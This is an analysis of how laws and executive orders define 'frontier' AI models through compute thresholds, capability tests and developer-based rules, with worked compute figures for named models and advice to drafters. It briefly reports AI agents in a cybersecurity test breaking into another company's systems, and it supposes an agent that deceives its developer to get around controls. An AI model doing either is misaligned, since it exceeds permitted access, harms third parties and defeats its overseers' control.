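Using a compute threshold only as a first filter helps most with over-inclusion, because later tests can clear a harmless model. It helps much less with under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches those tests. Inference, reinforcement learning and distillation all cause under-inclusion, so they are a problem even when the threshold is only a first filter.

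The EU can partly correct for under-inclusion, because the Commission can designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP. In California, New York and Illinois, the 10^26 FLOP threshold is the only thing that separates a frontier model from any other foundation model, and officials cannot add a dangerous smaller one, so the under-inclusion criticism applies in full. The over-inclusion criticism is weaker there than it first appears, because the duties are mostly to assess risks and disclose information, and Heim and Koessler think compute can reasonably trigger duties of that kind.

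### Capability tests

A law could define frontier models directly by whether they can do something dangerous. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and revise it as the technology changes. Such a definition would cover a dangerous distilled model but not a very large, harmless one.

Capability tests, however, give results late, and the results depend on the method, as with the cyber test in Executive Order 14409. Dangerous properties may emerge during training, when testers find them hardest to measure. Inference compute complicates capability tests too, because a reasoning model that fails a test with a minute to think may pass with an hour. A regulator would therefore have to specify how much compute testers should allow.

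Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to test for it. A compute threshold avoids this problem because it applies whatever the tests find, and the law can require developers above the threshold to run them.

Effective compute, which some companies use to decide when to test their models, tracks capability more closely than total training compute does. But Heim and Koessler consider it much harder to measure, and a regulator would need a reliable estimate of how much each secret improvement contributed.

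### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers, regardless of which models they build. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Some risks have little to do with any single model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method that would let it build powerful models. A developer might also run dozens of models, each below the compute threshold, together as one system. A company-based law can cover all of these cases. It can also require regular reports, so nobody has to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this approach with American financial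 regulation, where products change quickly and the rules often apply to the institution.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Proponents of such a threshold answer that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected businesses as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms.

They say less about dangerous models from smaller companies. They concede that company-based rules might not be adequate if the ability to help make biological weapons spread to models well behind the frontier, and they have no very good answer for how to regulate other companies. They maintain that the leading developers would still need rules of their own.

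Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute, combined with other measures, to a test based on the developer. They argue that the distinctive problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary considerably. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own draft still relies partly on a description of models, because it defines the covered research by its aim of producing models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company with a large and varied research budget would have to decide which projects had that aim.

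### Cost, users and combined tests

A law can also set a minimum training cost, as California's vetoed bill did. A fixed sum keeps cheap models exempt as computing prices fall, but it also exempts stronger models as chips and algorithms improve.

Besides compute, the EU already considers the number of users when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that proposes "reach" as an indicator of that risk. A model's reach is unknown before release, so it cannot trigger duties during training, but Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with compute to catch the most widely used models.

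The measures can also work in sequence. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute to identify which models to test, and the test results to determine which safeguards each model needs. They would also let a regulator exempt a model that had been in use for months without adding to the danger in question. To make later changes predictable, they suggest that the statute state its purpose, for example by limiting any new threshold to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk.

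Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a combined test for companies, under which the law would cover all of a developer's risky activities once it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or spent a set amount. The spending trigger would cover a rich laboratory whose best model was small and relied on heavy inference, but it would miss a start-up that distilled a dangerous model for a few million dollars. To cover that start-up, the law would need to let officials designate individual models, and they would need some way to find out that the model existed.

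## The definitions compared and applied to the same models

The table compares the main definitions. California's entry also represents New York and Illinois, whose definitions are almost identical.

| Definition | Purpose | What it regulates | Test | Who decides | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Frontier model" in research and industry | To discuss the leading models of a period, or make promises about them | Nothing by itself | Usually, whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones | Whoever uses the term | None |
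| "Dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110 | To inform the government about models that could threaten security | Companies developing such models, and owners of large clusters | Size, breadth and dangerous abilities; for reports, more than 10^26 operations | The company at first, under conditions set by the Commerce Department | Mandatory reports, until the revocation in January 2025 |
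| "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the EU AI Act | To reduce large-scale risks in the EU | Providers that put models on the EU market | Capabilities that match or exceed the most advanced models; the Act presumes these above 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, subject to the EU courts | Duties to test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model, with fines |
| "Frontier model" in California's SB 53 | To make developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk | Developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The developer, until the state takes it to court | Duties to publish and report, with civil penalties for large developers |
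| "Covered frontier model" in Executive Order 14409 | To give the government and defenders early access to models with strong cyber abilities | Nobody, though developers may take part | A classified threshold of cyber capability | The Director of the NSA | None directly |

The Californian category fits almost entirely inside the EU one. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations exceeds the EU's threshold more than tenfold, so if its developer sells it in the EU, the Act will normally presume that it has high-impact capabilities. Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations can have upper-tier duties in the EU but are not frontier models in California. SB 53, in the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts both integer and floating-point operations, while Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act counts only floating-point operations. In theory, a model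 trained mostly with integer operations could therefore exceed the Californian threshold and, on a literal reading, stay below the European one.

The two laws also start to apply at different points. A laboratory that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for research becomes a frontier developer in California when training begins. It would generally have no duties for that model in the EU, because the AI Act's definition excludes models used only for research before they go on the market.

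The EU defines systemic risk much more broadly than California defines catastrophic risk, but the two are closer in practice because the EU's voluntary code of practice concentrates on four dangers. Maldonado lists these as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Only manipulation has no close counterpart in California's SB 53.

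A company that disagrees with its classification has the clearest remedy in the EU, where it can submit arguments, respond to a draft decision and go to court. In California, the Attorney General enforces the civil penalty, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). No official there classifies a model in advance, so a dispute would probably surface only when the Attorney General brought a case. Executive Order 14409 creates no right enforceable against the government (section 5(c)), so a developer could not use the order itself to challenge an NSA designation.

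CalMatters reports that an earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General update the definition of "foundation model". Under the enacted law, officials can only recommend changes to the definitions. The state accepted public comments on the definitions until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

### Four named models

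The classifications below apply the legal texts to published figures and outside estimates, and none is an official ruling. The example models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | Research usage, at release | Above the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110? | Above the EU's 10^25 threshold? | Frontier model under SB 53? |
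|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes by ability, no by size | No | No | No |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, but the order was no longer in force | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | Depends on the number of training tokens | Depends on the models compared | Almost certainly not, and the order was no longer in force | Unsettled | Almost certainly not |

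Meta released **Llama 3.1 405B**, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024 after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The standard formula puts its training compute at 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published total. An error of 30 percent, the most the European Commission allows, would not move the model across either threshold.

Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. The standard formula does not count assignments, which store values. Adding one assignment for every calculation would double Llama's total to 7.6 × 10^25, still below the order's threshold. The Commerce Department nearly confirmed this result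 in September 2024, when it acknowledged that the threshold exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models in use.

Meta therefore had no duty to report Llama 3.1 405B under the interim test. The model could still have been a dual-use foundation model under section 3(k). It was trained on broad data, had many uses and more than enough parameters, and could be fine-tuned by anyone who downloaded the weights. No agency decided whether it was dangerous enough to meet the definition, or could easily be modified to become so.

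The EU AI Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Meta released the model before August 2025, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so if Meta notified the Commission in 2027, it would have a strong argument that a model from 2024 no longer belonged in the upper tier.

Even if that argument succeeded, Meta would probably not qualify for the exemption for open-source models in the lower tier. Its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission. Under the European Commission's guidelines, restrictions based on the number of users disqualify a licence from the exemption.

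**DeepSeek-V3** is a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, reporting results comparable to those of leading closed models. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The correct total would reach that threshold of 10^25 only if later training had used about twice as much compute as pretraining.

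The model was trained with well over 10^23 FLOP and generates text, so it almost certainly belongs in the EU's lower tier. The European Commission lends this classification some support by giving a model trained on broad text with 10^24 FLOP as an example of a likely general-purpose model.

Compute alone does not determine whether DeepSeek-V3 belongs in the upper tier, because Article 51 includes any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever compute it used. If DeepSeek-V3 had matched the most advanced models when the EU rules began to apply, it could have qualified without exceeding 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model exceeds that threshold or if the provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A provider could therefore have upper-tier duties without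 having to tell the Commission that its model qualified.

Neither American compute test covers DeepSeek-V3. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold, according to AGORA's text.

xAI released **Grok 4** in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if this outside estimate were nearly five times too high, the model would still exceed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Maldonado describes its predecessor, Grok 3, as the first model to pass 10^26.

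Grok 4 is therefore very probably a frontier model under SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026, after the model's release, so xAI would have to publish a transparency report only if it later deployed a substantially modified version.

In the EU, the release date could matter even more. If xAI offered Grok 4 there at launch, it did so a few weeks before the cutoff of 2 August 2025 and has until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies that later deadline to the model's entire lifecycle, including the provider's later development of it, so xAI could argue that updates released after the cutoff also have until August 2027. This argument would not work for a new model with its own large pretraining run.

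**Mistral Large 4.** This 2026 model from the French company Mistral has 49 billion active parameters. By the standard formula, pretraining would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion

Training the model on 20 trillion tokens would take 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Training it on 40 trillion would take 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Both token counts are plausible, since the European Commission's examples include two much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training after pretraining also counts. If it made up a fifth of the total compute, the model would cross the threshold with about 27 trillion pretraining tokens.

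Outsiders cannot determine the model's status in the EU without a reliable token count and some information about later training. Its status in California is much clearer, because pretraining alone would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

### Executive Order 14409 and the same models

The previous table omits Executive Order 14409 because outsiders cannot apply its classified threshold to any of the four models. The order's framework is also of little practical use for models already released, because it offers the government access before release.

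Claude Mythos is a more obvious candidate. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* names it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models whose ability to find and exploit serious software flaws prompted the order. The NSA would probably set a threshold that Mythos meets, but this is an inference from the order's history, not an official designation.

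Outsiders could classify more models if the government published thresholds like those it has used in export controls. De Mooy points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that those controls gave public figures for encryption strength and computer performance while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Cyber skill is harder to reduce to one number, so a public threshold for it would probably have to describe tasks.

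### A company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B

If a company downloads Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train all the parameters on about 2 trillion tokens, the model's total training compute rises from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Under the EU's one-third rule, the company would become the provider of a new model if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It used 13 percent, so it probably does not become a provider unless the Commission finds that the fine-tuning significantly changed the model.

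The result depends on Meta having published enough information to calculate the original model's training compute. If the company doing the fine-tuning could neither know nor estimate that figure, the fallback cutoff for a model with systemic risk would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same fine-tuning would exceed that cutoff, so the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the upper-tier duties.

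It may also be unclear who modified the model, for example when a customer supplies the data but the original developer runs the fine-tuning on its own servers. The European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases, so the developer could remain responsible for the modified model.

Under California's law, the modified model is not a frontier model, because it is below 10^26 operations even when Meta's training is counted. If the company used 7 × 10^25 operations instead, the total would be 1.08 × 10^26 and the result would be a frontier model. The company would probably still not be a frontier developer, because its own compute would be below the threshold. That compute would clearly exceed the EU's one-third cutoff.

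The original fine-tuning would not have triggered a report under Executive Order 14110 either. If the fine-tuning gave the model dangerous abilities, the new version could meet section 3(k), but this would not show that the original model was "easily modified". At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the fine-tuning would cost about $7 million.

Under Executive Order 14409, the purpose of the fine-tuning matters more than its size. Training the model on bank documents would probably not affect its status, while training it to attack computer networks might. The framework reportedly excludes open models, but it is unclear whether this would cover a private model built from public weights.

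### A laboratory distills a frontier model

Suppose a laboratory has a teacher model with 300 billion active parameters, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The laboratory uses the teacher to generate 1 trillion private tokens. It then trains a new student model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the 1 trillion from the teacher.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the teacher's tokens | 2 × 300 billion × 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 |
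| Training the student | 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Total under the EU's cumulative count | | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The student is in the EU's lower tier unless it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it. The total excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to generate tokens that were later discarded. If the laboratory had generated more than about 12 trillion tokens to select the best 1 trillion, the student's total would exceed 10^25 FLOP. Two students trained on the same final data could therefore have different legal status if one laboratory generated and discarded more tokens.

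The guidelines are also unclear about whether the student is a new model. The European Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle, and notes that distillation makes the boundary between models hard to draw. A student with its own large pretraining run looks like a new model, but one made by cutting parts out of the teacher looks more like another version of the teacher, and would then already be in the upper tier.

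If another company distilled the teacher by buying its answers through an online service, the lifecycle rule would not connect the two models. The company would be the provider of its own general-purpose model because it used more than 10^23 FLOP. But it might not be able to calculate the cumulative total accurately, because the compute used to generate the private tokens depends on the teacher's active parameters, which the seller may keep secret.

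The student is far below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so it is not a frontier model there whether or not the teacher's tokens count. New York's original distillation clause would not have covered it either, because the final training run would cost about $3.8 million at the same chip prices as before, less than the clause's $5 million minimum.

Executive Order 14110's compute test would not have required a report on the student model, but the student could have met the definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k) if it had retained a dangerous ability from its teacher model.

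Under Executive Order 14409, the student model could qualify on its cyber capabilities alone. But if the framework excludes open models, as reported, it would not cover a student model whose weights the laboratory planned to publish.

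## What companies and enforcers need a definition to settle

A company needs to know when its duties start and who has to prove how much compute a model used, and the compute figures for named models don't settle either question. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes five kinds of element a definition can use: technical inputs such as compute, tested capabilities, risk, how well regulators already understand a model, and the setting in which people use it. The choice affects how early a company can know the law applies, because it can plan its compute before training but can't test capabilities or count users until later.

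### When duties begin

A legal duty can begin when a company plans a large training run, when the run crosses the threshold, when the company's staff start using the model, or when customers receive it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because models can cause harm during testing, safety duties that begin only at release can come too late.

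Many of the EU AI Act's duties begin only when a company places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that internal use counts only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A laboratory that runs its customer-support service on an unreleased model has therefore placed that model on the market. If the laboratory uses the model only to write experimental code for its next model, it has a good argument that it has not placed the model on the market, even though this work may give the model access to the laboratory's most sensitive systems.

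The rules apply earlier to a model that the company does intend to sell in the EU. The law firm Freshfields explains that providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout the model's lifecycle, which begins with the first large pretraining run. If two laboratories carried out identical training runs, only the one planning an EU launch would therefore have these duties during the run.

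Under the text of California's SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, a large frontier developer's published framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that assessing internal use widens what companies must do to comply. Amendments to the bill made the summaries of these assessments confidential, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so the public sees little of the results.

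These provisions still leave gaps. SB 53 does not define "extensively", and a developer can replace the normal three-month reporting interval with another reasonable schedule. A model could cause damage in its first week of testing, long before the next summary is due. The duty to report incidents might not help either. Suppose an agent broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, and the losses stayed below $1 billion. The developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, and the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

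In their study for the EU, Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. Some companies will give notice of runs they later cancel, but a short notice takes little work. A full risk assessment at that stage would be mostly guesswork, because nobody can test the model yet. A law can avoid this problem by requiring notice and security measures when the company commits computing resources, tests before wide internal use, and a public report at release.

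### Proving the compute figure

Under both the EU and the state laws, developers measure their own compute. In the EU, their technical documentation must include the computing resources and energy used, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* adds that providers must keep records of how they estimated their compute.

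SB 53 does not require a developer to publish its training compute, even in its transparency report. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, but the Act does not generally require developers to keep training logs. A company that decides its model used 9 × 10^25 operations can therefore file nothing, and the Attorney General would need another reason to investigate.

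A developer would need records of each training stage to defend such a figure. These should show how many parameters were active, how many tokens the model processed, how many chips ran and for how long, and what share of their maximum speed the chips reached. The developer should also record where the starting weights came from and how it treated crashed runs and synthetic data.

With these records, an enforcer can calculate the total in two ways and compare the answers. Suppose a developer reports a dense model with 150 billion parameters, trained on 80 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

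6 × 150 billion × 80 trillion = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which is below the American threshold. The developer's cloud bill, however, shows 50,000 chips running for 90 days, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, they would have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The developer might have an innocent explanation, since the lower figure would be right if the chips had achieved only about 19 percent of their maximum speed, or if half of them had been running unrelated experiments. The enforcer would then know to ask for the utilization logs.

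Erben and colleagues include this kind of comparison among their methods for checking a declared figure. For undeclared runs, they discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, so they might exclude an engineer who only operates the training cluster. California's general whistleblower law could still protect that engineer.

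The law can also specify what happens when records are missing. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would require developers to keep safety, testing and incident records for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce them in a lawsuit, the court could draw an adverse inference, meaning it could assume the records would have hurt the developer's case. The bill does not apply this rule to compute logs, but a compute-based law could. Without such a rule, a developer near the threshold might benefit from keeping poor records.

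### Splitting the work to stay below the line

Regulated parties have often complied with the wording of a technical limit while defeating its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were never technically "in orbit". In 2022, after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The Commerce Department extended the restrictions to those versions a year later.

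An AI developer might try to stay under a compute threshold by dividing a training run, for example by pausing at 9 × 10^25 operations and resuming a month later under a new name. This would not work, because both the state laws and the EU rules add up the operations from both stages.

Splitting the training between companies is harder to deal with. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and transfers the weights to a sister company, which trains it with another 6 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model under SB 53, because the total is 1.2 × 10^26. But SB 53 counts affiliates only when calculating revenue, so neither company has used enough compute to be a "frontier developer" if that term is read narrowly, although a court might refuse to treat the two subsidiaries as separate. The EU rules are harder to avoid this way, because the second company used far more than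 a third of the original compute and would become a provider itself.

The Future of Life Institute bill includes companies under common control if they share day-to-day authority over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. It sensibly excludes passive investors and lenders, since an investment fund with stakes in two laboratories should not count as a frontier developer just because of their combined training runs. The bill also covers anyone who develops or controls a model with certain dangerous capabilities, however much compute it used, so a company could not avoid the bill by splitting a training run.

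### Who may change the definition

Once companies start designing around a threshold, it matters who can revise it and how much they can alter.

| Instrument | Who can change the threshold | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can object |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The legislature | Officials can only recommend changes |
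| FRONTIER Act, if passed | An Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | The official can raise the threshold but not lower it |
| California's vetoed SB 1047 | A state agency, from 2027 | The agency could not change the minimum training cost |
| Executive Order 14409 | The Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | The test must concern cyber capabilities |

A U.S. agency that changes a regulation must normally consult the public and then wait 30 to 60 days before the change takes effect. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months.

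Agencies can sometimes move faster. When the Commerce Department restricted Nvidia's modified chips in October 2023, it waived the normal waiting period. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe an agency that for decades issued weekly limits on farm product sales without the usual notice, because it could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. But an AI model threshold would not normally need weekly changes, so an agency would have trouble using that precedent to justify a routine update.

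### Legal limits on updating

A federal agency also needs authority from Congress to define the term, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made vague grants of authority less useful. For forty years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

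*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department interpreted the term to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the court would probably choose the better of the two interpretations itself.

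An agency would face the same risk if Congress regulated "the most advanced AI models" and left the agency to infer that it could set a compute threshold. Congress can largely avoid this by explicitly authorizing the agency to define the term. It did so in the federal pesticide law, which lets an official add to the definition of "pest" by declaring an organism to be one.

Even an explicit power to update a definition may not cover a new kind of test. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Suppose Congress creates a licensing system for frontier models and lets the Commerce Department update the "technical conditions". The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, and then developers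 learn to build very capable models with little compute. If the department switched to a capability test, a company could argue that Congress had never clearly approved such a large expansion.

Congress could respond by granting broader powers, but the nondelegation doctrine bars it from giving away its lawmaking power entirely. This test has been easy to pass because a statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935, and it upheld a delegation under the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FRONTIER Act should be fairly safe on all these points, since it names the official and the thresholds and states what any change must achieve. These limits apply to federal agencies, while state courts apply their own rules to state agencies.

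EU treaties limit delegation more strictly. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Commission to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. In a 2012 judgment about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that provisions requiring political choices are essential and belong to the legislature. The Commission could almost certainly raise the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the Act expressly gives it power to do so. Replacing "high-impact capabilities" with a test based on company revenue would change whom the Act is meant to regulate, so it would need new legislation.

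### Adaptability and predictability

A definition can also be written to adjust over time. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model reasonably expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. As algorithms improved, the second condition would have brought in models trained with less compute. The final version replaced that condition with a minimum training cost. This would have excluded models that were cheap to train, possibly including capable ones that the earlier version covered, but developers could have applied it far more easily.

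A law could also regulate models that officials do not yet understand. American chemicals law treats a substance as new if it does not appear on a government list, and imposes extra requirements until it does. An AI law could drop a model from the frontier category once regulators had enough experience with it. This fits the original concern about unpredictable new models. But someone would have to decide when regulators knew a model well enough, and a well-understood model can still be dangerous.

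Arnold and Bernardo identify three common worries about letting officials update a definition: companies may be unable to plan, the agency may extend the law far beyond its original purpose, and it may lack the expertise to choose well. They recommend a statement of purpose, reviews at fixed intervals, and enough money and expert advice for whoever makes the decision. However, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that American agencies often treat scheduled reviews as a formality.

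The timing of a threshold change deserves as much attention as the number. If a company commits to a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in March and an agency lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in June, the company has duties it did not plan for. A delay before the change takes effect would help, but a long run might still be in progress when the delay ends. The agency could instead apply the lower threshold only to runs that start after a stated date, while still requiring a report on any model already in training. There is a good case for letting an agency raise or lower the threshold within limits set by the legislature, and for leaving a change in the type of test to the legislature.

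### Fair notice and the cost of mistakes

A company can plan around a changing definition only if it can find out what the definition currently requires. American constitutional law also bars the government from punishing a company that had no fair notice of a rule. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings that two broadcasters had violated indecency rules, because the FCC had adopted its stricter policy after the broadcasts. An AI agency would have the same problem if it announced a new capability test in June and penalized a company for a model released that March.

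Vague wording can also give enforcers too much discretion. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it covers people who break a website's terms of service or their employer's rules against checking social media at work. Prosecutors brought some such cases before courts narrowed the law. One appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

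The definition can be less exact for a reporting duty if the report is short and an honest mistake carries no penalty. It can be even less exact for a voluntary scheme, as the secret threshold under Executive Order 14409 illustrates. It needs to be clearest where a company could lose a great deal of money or have to withdraw a model.

The maximum penalties differ widely. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, a limit that California's legislators reduced from $10 million. The EU's maximum is 3 percent of annual revenue, which would be $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. SB 53 excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. It has no similar exception for a developer that fails to publish a report because it miscounted its compute, although the penalty depends on how serious the violation was.

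A definition that covers too many developers also costs money. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and argues that it makes an exceptional set of rules less targeted. A company that wrongly believes it is covered may pay for audits and delay a harmless product. If a covered company wrongly believes it is exempt, a dangerous model may go unexamined until after an accident. The second error can do far more harm to the public, which is a reason to require early notices from many companies and make them cheap to file, but not to impose the full set of duties in every doubtful case.

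Letting a developer ask for a binding answer before it acts could reduce both errors. The EU's rebuttal procedure partly does this for models above the threshold. California has no comparable procedure for a company that is unsure how to count its synthetic data.

### One company under several definitions

A company that sells the same model in Europe and the United States may have to classify it separately under each law. It may also need more than one compute total, because only the EU has detailed rules on synthetic data.

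A model covered by both California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act is subject to different disclosure rules under each. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 requires public transparency reports, while the EU's similar obligations require disclosure directly to regulators. A company can't simply publish what it submits to EU regulators, because that may contain trade secrets or details useful to attackers.

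Maldonado expects the definitions to diverge further and wants Congress to prevent this with a single federal definition. A common definition would save legal costs and make companies' reports easier to compare, but any mistake in it would apply in every jurisdiction.

Arnold and Bernardo argue that policies aimed at different risks should cover different models. It makes sense to test cyber skill for a program that gives banks early access to hacking tools, and to count users for a law about faults spreading through thousands of products. Using a threshold of 10^26 operations for both would make the definitions consistent but would fit neither purpose well.

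Governments can remove much of the extra cost without adopting the same threshold. They could agree on which operations count and which records a company must keep, so that a company could use the same logs for every regulator. They could also accept each other's reports. SB 53 already allows this for incident reporting. California can designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule then complies with the state's. The small variations in wording between the state laws serve no purpose and are harder to defend.

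### A checklist for drafters

- State which event starts each duty, and deal with internal use separately from release.
- Specify which operations and training stages count, who calculates the total, and how long the company must keep the records behind it.
- Decide what a court may assume if those records are missing.
- Add together training by companies under common control, but exclude passive investors.
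- Name the official who can change the threshold, in which direction, and for what purpose.
- Set review dates, and say how a change affects training runs already in progress.
- Make the line clearer as the penalties rise, and give companies a way to get a binding answer in advance.
- Copy the counting and reporting rules of existing laws unless the new law's purpose requires different ones.
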